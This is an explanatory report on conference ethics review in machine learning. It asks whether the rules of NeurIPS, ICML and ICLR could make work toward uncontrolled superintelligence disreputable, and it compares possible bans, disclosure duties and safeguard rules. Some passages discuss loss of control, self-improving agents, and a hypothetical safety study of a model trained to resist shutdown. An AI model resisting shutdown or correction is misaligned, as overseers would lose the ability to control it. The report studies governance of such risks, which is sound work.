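# Conference ethics review in machine learning, and whether it could make work on uncontrolled superintelligence disreputable

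## How machine learning research is published and what a conference can withhold

When a machine learning conference reviews a paper, it considers whether the research is correct and new. It may also consider how the research might affect people, and this part of peer review is called ethics review. Machine learning is the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, and its researchers publish mostly at conferences, while most other sciences rely on journals. The three most influential conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In 2020 NeurIPS began asking every author to discuss their work's effects on society, and all three conferences now have ethics rules of some kind.

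Organisers wrote those rules to address harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of research subjects. Whether the same rules could also make it disreputable to work towards AI that far surpasses people and nobody can control depends first on how a paper gets into a conference and what the conference can offer.

### From submission to decision

NeurIPS 2026 followed the usual process. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of 4 May for registering an abstract and 6 May for uploading the full paper, with decisions due on 24 September. The main text can be up to nine pages long, followed by references, any appendices and the paper checklist, a fixed list of questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact that every author must answer. Authors leave their names off the paper, and reviewers are also anonymous. If a paper breaks rules like these,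 the chairs can desk-reject it, which means rejecting it without judging its science.

The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook describes the remaining steps. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and a matching system uses the bids to assign the papers. Each reviewer writes an assessment, gives marks out of four for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and adds an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). To earn a 6, a paper must have "groundbreaking impact on one or more areas of AI" and no unaddressed ethical considerations. So a method that makes AI models better at nearly everything tends to score well because it affects so many areas, unless a reviewer sees an ethical problem in that broad effect.

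An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher, handles a batch of papers. The area chair reads the reviews and writes a first summary to tell the authors what would change the outcome. The authors reply and discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair, who then confer without them. The area chair makes the decisions and goes over them with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The program chairs run the whole process. The reviewers and chairs together form the program committee.

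A paper's acceptance does not depend on reviewers' scores alone. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that many area chairs fought for papers that reviewers had disagreed about, and often won. Other papers with high ratings were rejected because an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process. Ethics reviewers comment on papers that a reviewer or area chair has flagged, and the authors may respond, but ethics reviewers have no vote. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, and NeurIPS reserves this for extreme cases. A few hundred area chairs and senior area chairs who shared a view about a kind of research could therefore change a conference's programme a good deal, with or without the ethics reviewers.

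### The scale of reviewing

The NeurIPS main track received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning peer review, reports 30,709 for 2026, up 42% from 2025. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), a guide to the conference for the cloud company Nebius, reports 7,896 accepted main-track papers and about 35,000 attendees. The other figures below come from the 2025 chairs, ICML's fact sheet (2026) and ICLR's retrospective on its review process (2026).

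| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 7,896 | about 26% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | about 27% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

ICLR's percentage is of all submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew, many presumably after seeing poor reviews, and 779 that the chairs desk-rejected. ICLR accepted about 39% of the papers that stayed in until a decision. It is also the fastest-growing conference. It had 490 submissions in 2017, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), and *Change the Funnel* puts the likely number for 2027 above 60,000.

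The number of reviewers and chairs has not kept up with submissions. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs for its main track in 2025, or 13 papers per area chair and 108 per senior area chair. ICML 2026 had 98 papers per senior area chair, based on the staffing figures in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). It also had 56 ethics reviewers, or one for every 440 submissions. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), which proposes a system of credits for good reviewing, argues that few senior area chairs have the time or inclination to go through that many papers, although conferences often leave borderline cases to them. The NeurIPS chairs concede that growth brings in less experienced reviewers and makes decisions noisier. The same people would have to apply any new ethical rule in the same few weeks.

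### Why acceptance matters

A doctoral thesis in machine learning often consists of a few conference papers bound together, and hiring committees and company recruiters look for the top conferences on a CV. Institutions advertise how many of their papers are accepted. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, 94 in the main conference and 16 in its workshops. Aarhus University's computer science department called its result a "major research milestone" in *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* (2026).

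A leak at ICLR 2026 also showed how much acceptance matters to people. Someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviewing, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of the submissions. The organisers immediately received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressure to raise or lower their scores. ICLR reset every score to what it had been before authors replied to their reviews, and gave each paper a new area chair. It banned the members of its own community who had taken part, but many of the offenders came from outside it.

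Acceptance is valuable, but that does not make rejection a disgrace. NeurIPS rejects about three in four submissions every year, so nearly every researcher in the field has had papers rejected. Luck also plays a large part. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently, each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps rejected papers private unless their authors opt, within two weeks, to make them public, so colleagues seldom learn that a paper was rejected, and even less often why. ICLR leaves rejected papers and their reviews on OpenReview for anyone to read, but rejection there is too common to single anyone out. A rejected author loses several months and a line on the CV, but rejection barely affects the author's reputation, which is what a norm acts through.

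### Norms, stigma and taboo

A professional norm is a shared expectation about what members of a profession do, which they uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Stigma is a loss of standing among colleagues because of the kind of work a person does. A taboo is a norm so strong that colleagues no longer weigh the benefits of the forbidden thing against its drawbacks, and a person can lose standing just by proposing it.

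Norms in machine learning vary widely in strength. NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to release their code, but a researcher who doesn't can still publish, though they may face some complaints. Plagiarism is close to taboo, and nobody defends a plagiarised paper by arguing that its results were useful.

A state enforces laws on everyone in its territory with fines or prison, whether or not their colleagues disapprove of what they did. A company policy binds employees only while they work there and management keeps the policy. A norm isn't tied to one place or organization, so it can still apply when a researcher moves from a university in Toronto to a start-up in Singapore. But it doesn't constrain people who don't care what their colleagues think, or whose colleagues all do the same work and approve of it.

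A conference rule is between a policy and a norm. The organisers write it down and enforce it as an employer would, but they are members of the profession and mostly serve for a year or two before returning to their own research. Such a rule can record an existing norm, but it is much less certain that it can create one where most members see nothing wrong.

### The research in question

Most conference ethics rules deal with application harm, which is harm traceable to a particular use of a system, such as surveillance or discrimination in lending. General-capability research has no particular use, because it makes AI systems more able across many tasks at once. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Uncontrolled superintelligence is AI far more able than people in nearly all fields, built without a reliable way for people to control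 it.

Papers that might contribute to uncontrolled superintelligence are submitted as ordinary machine learning research. One example is HyperAgents, a main-track paper at NeurIPS 2026 that Sokolov and Kogan describe. An agent here is an AI program that carries out tasks by itself. Earlier self-improving agents got better at their tasks through a procedure that people had designed and fixed. HyperAgents combines the agent that does the task and the agent that improves it into one program, and makes the improvement procedure itself editable. Many of those who fear superintelligence expect it to come from AI that improves AI. Yet the paper belongs to a respectable line of research, and Nebius gave it and 19 others prizes of computing time.

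People who want work on uncontrolled superintelligence stigmatised believe that losing control of such a system could be irreversible, and many doubt that laws will come in time or reach every country. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A prohibition is a matter for law and goes further than professional disapproval. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has long dismissed the danger. Other opponents object that a stigma would hit useful and harmless research because nobody can say where dangerous research begins.

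### Three ways a venue can carry a norm

A venue, meaning any conference or journal that selects papers by peer review, can refuse to publish certain kinds of work. NeurIPS already refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Refusal withholds what authors most want from a conference, but it needs a written rule behind it. NeurIPS tells area chairs to counter the biases they see in reviews and warns them that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment. An area chair who follows that advice will discount a reviewer's mere distaste for a topic. Scientists have good reason to want this protection, and it means that reviewers' private disapproval is supposed to have no effect until the conference makes it policy.

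A milder method is to make authors disclose and reflect. The checklist is meant to prompt authors to think about the consequences of their research, and having to write them down might lead some to choose their next project differently. NeurIPS can compel disclosure, and it now requires authors with accepted papers to list their funding and their competing interests over the previous 36 months. It is gentler about societal harm, telling reviewers to reward authors, rather than punish them, for being open about possible negative effects. That is sensible if the aim is honesty, but it also means that admitting to a danger should not count against an author.

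The remaining method is to show publicly what the profession honours. NeurIPS 2025 had 87 oral presentations and 5,290 posters, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025), so a talk is a rare distinction. Invitations to speak are rarer. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) announced 13 invited speakers across the conference's three sites, on subjects from reinforcement learning (training by reward) to AI's effects on communities and energy systems. Prizes are the clearest signal. For the main-track awards, the program chairs started with about 85 candidates, roughly 15 nominated by area chairs and 70 selected by high reviewer scores (NeurIPS, 2026). They voted to cut the list to 14, heard each paper's area chair argue for it, and chose four Best Papers and two runners-up.

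One of the four, Nemotron-Cascade, is clearly general-capability research. It presents a way of training general-purpose reasoning models on one domain after another, so that each stage can have its own settings and later stages mostly keep the gains of earlier ones. The resulting model, small by current standards at 14 billion parameters, beat its much larger teacher on three coding evaluations and reached silver-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model is a long way from superintelligence, but in December 2026 the field's largest conference gave one of its highest honours to a better method for making models generally more capable. A norm against work on uncontrolled superintelligence would have to take hold in a field that honours this kind of research.

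### Four conditions

To make work on uncontrolled superintelligence disreputable, conferences first need a rule that specifies which work it covers. "Do not build dangerous AI" is too vague for an area chair handling 13 papers to apply. A rule against all general-capability research would be clear enough, but it would cover a large part of the programme, including Nemotron-Cascade. A usable rule has to be more specific than the first and narrower than the second.

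Reviewers must also recognise work towards superintelligence. They see nine pages about a training method, without the authors' names and usually without being told what the authors' employer plans to do with the result. The abstract tends to make it clear when a paper is about a weapon or a face-recognition system, but a step towards superintelligence may look like a modest gain in efficiency.

Refusing a paper works as a sanction only if the author loses something by it. A doctoral student who needs one more paper to graduate clearly does, but a senior engineer whose salary depends on a product's performance may lose little. Ordinary rejections are common and carry little shame, so a refusal on ethical grounds would carry stigma only if other people could tell it apart from an ordinary rejection.

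Finally, the work must not simply go elsewhere. Another large conference takes submissions within months. Authors can post a preprint, a public version of the paper that needs no reviewer's approval, and NeurIPS allows this even while it is reviewing the paper. They can also do the research inside a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, and never publish it.

Refusal has to meet all four conditions. Withholding honours requires less, because the next conference does not offer the same prize, and because the program chairs would have to recognise the work among 85 candidates instead of 30,709 submissions. The chairs could begin without a new rule.

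## What conference codes forbid and whether they cover loss of control

A conference can withhold prizes at its chairs' discretion, but it needs a written rule before it can refuse a kind of research. The main rules of this sort in machine learning are in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which ICML has adapted. NeurIPS adopted the Code in April 2023 after several years of drafting. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, the committee's chairs, Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother), Luccioni and Raji, called it an initial version that would evolve with the field. The 2026 handbook reprints the Code with small edits and adds that NeurIPS may investigate a paper at any time, even after publication. The handbook does not mention loss of control, superintelligence or AI that improves itself.

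### What NeurIPS bans, discourages and asks about

NeurIPS bans two kinds of research outright. It does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits the circulation of work that builds on illegal activity or makes it easier. If a country outlawed the development of superintelligence, as Hinton and Bengio have asked governments to do, a paper that contributed to that development there would arguably break the second ban as the Code is now written.

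Most of the other firm requirements are about how researchers work. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate, follow their institution's procedures for research on people and respect the licences of the datasets they use. They should stop using a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, unless they are auditing or criticising it. NeurIPS also says that nobody should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as race or sexuality. That reads like a ban, but NeurIPS does not say it will reject such papers, whereas it does say so for weapons.

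In one clause, NeurIPS "strongly" discourages, but does not forbid, any work that someone could use to deny people their rights, including the rights to liberty and security. Someone could use almost any capable AI system that way, so area chairs who took the clause literally would have to disapprove of a large part of the conference programme.

The remaining clauses ask authors to consider whether the technology could discriminate against people, deceive them or damage the environment. They also ask whether someone could foreseeably use it to injure or kill, and whether it could cause serious accidents. NeurIPS says authors who see a risk of such accidents should recommend or build protections against it. It also proposes that people who release models with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. Reviewers can complain if authors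 ignore these questions, but a troubling answer does not by itself disqualify a paper.

### Where the weapons ban came from

The weapons ban is different because it forbids a goal. NeurIPS will not publish a paper with that goal, however good the science is, and discussing the risks does not make the paper acceptable.

The ban is newer than most of the related guidance. In 2021 the NeurIPS board had a committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars draw up the conference's first public ethics guidelines. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) lists injury to living beings among the points on which authors should reflect. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, adapted those guidelines in 2022. Its guidelines include the question of whether a method could become part of a weapon, but they do not ban such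 work. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that NeurIPS released a first draft of its Code that year. The ban may date from that draft, and it was certainly in place once NeurIPS had adopted the Code. The chairs did not mention the ban in their announcement.

It is unclear whether NeurIPS has ever rejected a paper under the ban. The ethics chairs' accounts of 2022 and 2023 mention no weapons case. NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 53 main-track papers that year for failing to comply with the Code, but does not break them down by clause. Rejected papers normally stay private, so outsiders could easily have missed a case. NeurIPS (2026) reports that it has occasionally rejected papers for gross violations of the Code, and that it gave those authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Those rejections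 were probably for other violations, since a paper whose whole purpose was a deadlier weapon seems hard to revise into compliance.

People can learn from a ban what a profession will not do, even if the ban is never used. In its handbook, NeurIPS gives a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal as an example of a violation so clear that reviewers need not consult an ethics reviewer and should simply report it to the area chair.

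Weapons are a fairly easy case, though. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, defined lethal autonomous weapons in one sentence, as systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that the danger from such weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligence, because machine learning already lets weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. NeurIPS probably also lost little by banning weapons work, because a researcher who works on drones can usually submit a tracking method as computer vision, and its "primary goal" is then to track objects.

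### ICML's exemption for speculative risks

ICML has not copied the NeurIPS ban. In *Research Ethics*, the page with its 2026 rules, ICML gives weapons as an example of an application directly connected to human rights and asks authors to discuss the risks thoughtfully. It refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller treatment. But under ICML's own wording, a paper that NeurIPS would have to refuse could appear at ICML if it discussed the dangers well enough.

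ICML reviewers can flag a paper under six headings: discrimination and bias, inappropriate applications and impact, responsible research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, and research integrity. The NeurIPS review form has a flag for "safety and security", but ICML has none for safety, and its example of a security problem is a paper that might expose people's personal information. A reviewer worried about loss of control would have to flag the paper under inappropriate applications, even if it had no application.

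Under legal compliance, ICML lists eight practices that the EU AI Act bans, and makes authors responsible for complying where the Act applies. These include using AI to manipulate people into significant harm, score them on their social behaviour, predict from their personality whether they will commit a crime, or build face-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. All eight are things a company or government might do to people with a finished system. The list shows that a conference can adopt specific prohibitions from outside the profession, and that such prohibitions are much easier to write for uses than for methods.

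The most important sentence for general-capability research comes before the flags, where ICML tells authors that they do not have to comprehensively cover the risks of people applying a general-purpose method in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". ICML says such risks may lie beyond a paper's reasonable scope.

ICML added that sentence in 2025. In an early version of ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the page that then held these rules, authors had to explain their decisions and possible mitigations "whenever there are risks" associated with their work. The 2024 version of ICML's *Publication Ethics* kept that expectation, added the flags, and told authors of weapons papers to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks. The 2025 version of ICML's *Publication Ethics* relaxed several of these duties at once:

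| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Any associated with the work | Those "directly associated" with it |
| Mitigation | Expected | Strongly encouraged where feasible |
| Weapons papers | Should recommend ways to reduce risks | May recommend them, where appropriate |
| General-purpose methods | No exemption | Need not cover speculative risks comprehensively |

In 2026 ICML replaced *Publication Ethics* with two pages, one on research and one on peer review, and moved the exemption to the research page unchanged. The EU's bans took effect on 2 February 2025. That explains why ICML added its list that year, but not why it relaxed the other duties.

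The idea behind the exemption is older. TMLR has asked authors since 2022 to discuss the consequences of their work "while avoiding excessive speculation". ICML (2023) asked authors about any negative effects on society, and gave "a direct path to negative applications" as one example. By 2025 directness had become a condition. There is a good case for this. Someone who finds a faster way to train neural networks cannot list every use people might make of them, and a conference that insists on it will get thousands of similar paragraphs that nobody reads.

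The exemption is narrower than it looks. It covers methods that people *apply* in unforeseeable or speculative ways. If an agent rewrites its own code and its developers can no longer correct it, nobody has misapplied the method, and a reviewer could argue that the risk is directly associated with it. The exemption also excuses authors only from a comprehensive treatment, so a reviewer could still ask for a paragraph. But most authors would reply that loss of control is speculative, and the text would support reviewers who agreed.

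### Two readings of safety and security

NeurIPS has no such exemption, so the meanings of "safety" and "security" matter more there. Under safety, authors should consider foreseeable situations in which a technology's "direct application, side effects, or potential misuse" could harm people. Under security, they should consider whether applications could cause serious accidents when deployed in the real world.

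On a broad reading, this already includes loss of control. A system that its operators can no longer shut down would be a serious accident in the ordinary sense, and "side effects" has to include unintended harm. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) support this reading better than the Code does. Under their "Governable AI" principle, developers should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. That is close to the opposite of loss of control, and NeurIPS suggested that reviewers ask whether authors had considered it.

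Researchers disagree about whether a loss of control is "foreseeable", a word that can cover unlikely events. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio say they foresee it, but LeCun would answer that they are imagining it. An area chair who had to decide whether authors should have foreseen it would be taking a side in that argument.

On a narrow reading, both clauses are about particular applications. The security clause refers to "applications" that someone has "deployed", and a training method is neither. The 2023 guidelines, which also call for an off switch, acknowledge that most papers are about general-purpose methods, while ethical concerns are easier to see in deployed applications such as surveillance systems. They add that effects on the world often come from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to hold any one paper responsible. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*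 (2024) give autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples of safety and security concerns. Similarly, in 2023 ICLR sent papers on language models with potential ethical biases to its ethics committee only if there was deployment or immediate harm.

Most of the drafters probably had the narrow reading in mind, but the broad one is reasonable for some papers. HyperAgents, the NeurIPS 2026 paper, describes agents that edit their own improvement procedure, and its authors can foresee that these agents might change in unwanted ways. With Nemotron-Cascade, a training method for reasoning models, a loss of control would depend on other people's later decisions about what to train and how much freedom to give it. The broad reading is hard to justify there, unless authors are answerable for everything that others build on their work.

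Even if NeurIPS adopted the broad reading, authors would only have to discuss loss of control and, under the security clause, recommend protections. Reviewers could penalize a paper that didn't, because the handbook lists unaddressed ethical considerations as a possible reason for the lowest score and treats failure to discuss a method's dual uses (harmful as well as beneficial) as a clear ethics concern. The area chair may then ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. But if the authors discuss the danger candidly, they have met the requirement and their paper can go ahead.

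### Three possible rules

A conference that wanted to go further could adopt a ban modeled on the weapons clause: "We do not accept research whose primary goal is to build superintelligence that people cannot reliably control." It could instead adopt a disclosure rule, under which authors would have to explain how any method that makes AI more able across many tasks, or lets it improve itself, might affect people's ability to correct and shut down the resulting systems. Or it could adopt a safeguards rule and accept work that builds a self-improving or highly autonomous system only if the authors show that they contained the system and could stop it.

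A conference with one of these rules might receive a paper about an agent that rewrites its own training code, with an introduction that calls the agent a step towards superintelligence. It might instead receive the same paper without that remark. Other submissions might include a theorist's proof of the conditions under which a system that changes its own learning rule will keep getting better, or a paper by safety researchers who trained a model to resist shutdown so that they could test ways of detecting such behaviour.

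| Paper | Ban by primary goal | Duty to disclose | Duty to show safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares superintelligence as its aim | Refuse, unless "safe" is enough to get around the ban | Accept with a discussion | Accept if contained |
| Same paper, aim deleted | Accept | Accept with a discussion | Accept if contained |
| Theory of self-improvement | Accept | Accept with a sentence or two | Rule does not apply |
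| Safety study of a dangerous system | Accept | Accept with a discussion | Accept if contained |

The ban has a gap even where it looks strongest, because people who design weapons want them to be lethal, but nobody wants to lose control of an AI system. The agent paper would describe its goal as *safe* superintelligence, probably sincerely. The conference could close the gap by refusing any paper whose primary goal is superintelligence until researchers have found a reliable way to control it. Reviewers would then have to judge whether such a method exists, regardless of the authors' good intentions.

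Authors could still easily get around the revised ban by deleting the remark. NeurIPS reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and are not allowed to try to find out, so they cannot compare it with what the authors' employer says about its plans. The funding statement might give a clue, but authors supply it only after acceptance. NeurIPS could investigate later, but a company's ambition to build superintelligence would not prove that building it was the primary goal of a particular paper by its staff.

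A ban of this kind would still have some effect. If researchers could no longer say in a NeurIPS paper that they were working towards superintelligence, students would notice that people had to hide this aim. The drawback is that everyone else would know less about what the research was for. The ban's main advantage over a rule against whole kinds of methods is that it would not affect the theory paper or the safety paper, because the researchers who wrote them have other goals.

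The disclosure rule depends on a paper's method, so authors gain nothing by deleting their aim. Its weakness is that they could respond that they foresee no risks. *Phases of Muon* (2026), a theoretical study of a method for training neural networks, answers yes to the question of whether the work conforms to the NeurIPS Code. It remarks that "the downstream effects of theory are long" and therefore hard to mitigate, and concludes that its authors do not anticipate any risks. That is a fair answer for such a paper, but the proof about self-improvement could be submitted with the same answer, and a reviewer would have no good way to show that the answer was wrong.

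More specific questions would help with the agent papers, such as whether the system changed its own code or training, whether a person approved each change, and whether anyone tried to shut it down while it was running and succeeded. Reviewers can check the answers against the paper's methods and notice when they are missing. Theorists could say almost nothing in reply, because they have no system to describe. ICML would have to amend its exemption before requiring answers, or authors would cite the exemption as a reason not to give them.

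Of the three, only the safeguards rule could keep the agent paper out whether or not its authors declare their aim. Most academic authors could probably satisfy it, for example by showing that they ran the agent on isolated machines and could cut the power. But people usually fear a much more capable system that somebody else builds later with the published method, rather than the agent in the paper, and a successful shutdown test today is weak evidence about the later system. If the rule also required evidence about future systems, hardly anyone could meet it, so it would become a ban on research into self-improvement.

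The theory paper raises the same problem more clearly, since it has no system to contain. The rule must either exempt the paper or stop the conference from publishing theory on the subject. Exempting it is more sensible, although a good theorem about self-improvement might do more to bring about superintelligence than any one agent.

Whether the safety paper would pass review depends on how the conference words the rule. If authors had to show that people can always shut their system down, a successful study of a model that resists shutdown would break the rule. The rule should therefore require authors to contain the experiment. NeurIPS already makes a similar distinction. It lets researchers use a withdrawn dataset to audit it, and it asks those who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. An exception for the study of dangerous systems would give other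 authors a reason to describe their work as safety research, so reviewers would have to look at what the experiments measured as well as the aims stated in the introduction.

A disclosure rule would be the easiest for a conference to introduce. NeurIPS already has a flag for safety and security, and it could add loss of control to the examples it gives ethics reviewers without rewriting the Code. A safeguards rule would also require people who can judge whether containment is adequate, and ethics reviewers are already scarce.

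## Asking authors about impact, from the 2020 NeurIPS statement to the checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required all authors to write a broader impact statement describing the good and bad effects their research might have on society. A year later it replaced that requirement with the paper checklist. Researchers have read the statements, surveyed people who wrote them and looked at what authors did after the change, so there is good evidence about what happens when a conference asks authors about harm.

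### A proposal to reviewers

Computer scientists usually introduce their papers by describing the good their work will do. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, compared this to doctors writing about the benefits of a treatment and ignoring its side effects. They first published the piece in March 2018 as a blog post for a group of young researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals consider all "reasonable" effects, both good and bad, and support their claims with citations. In many fields, reviewers could start doing this right away, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

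They suggested starting with press coverage to decide what was reasonable. If the media had paid a lot of attention to a harm relevant to a paper, the authors should address it. By that test, anyone writing a paper on self-improving agents would now have to discuss loss of control, because the press has covered warnings about it for years. Reviewers could apply the test without deciding whether the warnings are right, whereas they would have to decide that if the rule covered only "foreseeable" harms. The test is still rough, since reporters cover some far-fetched dangers and miss some real ones.

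Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make such predictions when they apply for grants, but only about benefits. The reply also works well for superintelligence, because a researcher who expects very capable AI to cure diseases is speculating about the same future systems as one who expects people to lose control of them.

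They also thought that some research would do more harm than good, even if researchers and governments did what they could to limit the damage. They asked reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for such research, but wanted conferences to keep publishing the papers. They proposed that the profession instead stigmatize people who kept choosing harmful projects, making it hard for them to get a job, tenure or a promotion, as it is for plagiarists. NeurIPS adopted the idea of disclosure but not the career penalties.

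### What NeurIPS required in 2020

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every paper to include a statement of its "potential broader impact" and asked authors to cover "ethical aspects and future societal consequences". They had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, so a long one left no less space for results.

NeurIPS (2020) gave authors a generous exemption. In its answers to their questions, it said they could write that a discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". It even gave theorists a sentence to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". It gave other authors a few sentence openings to complete, on positive effects, negative effects and what might happen if the system failed. Reviewers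 would check whether authors had addressed the question adequately, but NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of this section.

The exemption for general work matters a great deal here because it fits general-capability research so well. In 2020, an author could decline to discuss a method's effects on the grounds that the method was general.

Separately from the statement, NeurIPS said in the same call that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. Its examples were work that creates or reinforces unfair bias and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury", which resembles the later weapons ban. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), said NeurIPS would send papers with possible ethical problems to additional reviewers and accept them only if those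 reviewers also assessed them positively.

Some people who cared about AI safety welcomed the new rule without expecting much of the statements. One commenter on the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* predicted that some authors would add fluff to look as if they cared about safety, but still called the rule a small win because it might make safety research more acceptable in the field over time. Another commenter cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

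### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Half had 138 words or fewer, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

To count the authors who had opted out, Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer. They assumed that anyone who wrote more had made an attempt. By this count 185 papers, or 10%, opted out, including 45 of 74 cases that they found ambiguous. The share depended strongly on the subject:

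| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers had a statement of some kind, although NeurIPS had told theorists that they could skip it. That suggests a fair amount of goodwill, or at least caution. The opt-out rate was lower for papers written entirely in industry (7%) than for those written entirely at universities (11%), but the industry figure is based on only eight opt-outs among 122 papers.

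The statements were more positive than negative. On average they contained 4.6 words meaning something like "positive" and 3.6 meaning something like "negative". Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author who mentions a medical use probably means it as a benefit without saying so. But Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues at Northwestern University got the same impression from reading a sample of 300 statements closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the Northwestern group found that some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or declared that there were none.

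Nanayakkara's group also sorted the statements by theme. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a model works) in 10% each, and jobs in 6%. Loss of control is not on that list, although a few authors may have raised something like it under robustness. The word "safety" appeared 202 times in the full set of statements, about half as often as "privacy", and some of those mentions of safety were probably about cars and robots.

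Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) point out in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that projecting risks and harms is "by no means trivial". Authors who were untrained in this and facing a deadline naturally wrote about harms they had already heard colleagues discuss. By 2020 machine learning researchers had been arguing about bias and privacy for years. An open question about impact therefore seems to bring out concerns a profession already has. A conference that wanted authors to think about loss of control would probably have to mention it.

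### The statement in the GPT-3 paper

The longest statement of 2020, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words, more than 1% of the words in all 1,898 statements. GPT-3 was the language model from which the company later developed ChatGPT. OpenAI could have claimed the exemption for general work, since the point of the paper was that one model could do many different tasks after seeing a few examples. Instead, some of the paper's authors worked mainly on analyzing the model's effects, and the paper credits them for it.

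According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statement covers misuse, fairness and energy use. The authors considered people who might use the model to produce disinformation, spam or phishing messages. They also tested what the model wrote about gender, race and religion, and reported the stereotypes they found. Finally, they discussed the energy needed to train such a large model and to run it afterwards.

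"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, did not discuss loss of control. Its authors almost certainly knew of the idea, since OpenAI had talked publicly about the dangers of highly capable AI since its founding, and they included Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who both took those dangers seriously. They probably left it out because GPT-3 could not have escaped anyone's control. It continued whatever text a person gave it and then stopped. NeurIPS had asked about the consequences of the authors' own work, and a section about losing control of GPT-3 would have looked silly in 2020.

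But the paper also showed that making a language model much larger made it much more capable, and other companies responded by building larger models. People who fear superintelligence would count that among the paper's most important effects. The authors described what people might do with GPT-3 but did not discuss where a race to build bigger models might lead. NeurIPS gave the paper one of its Best Paper Awards. This example suggests that authors can take a disclosure rule seriously and still leave out the danger most relevant to a norm against uncontrolled superintelligence.

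### What authors thought of the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The results are suggestive at best, partly because Abuhamad and Rheault found respondents through social media, email lists and online chat groups, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

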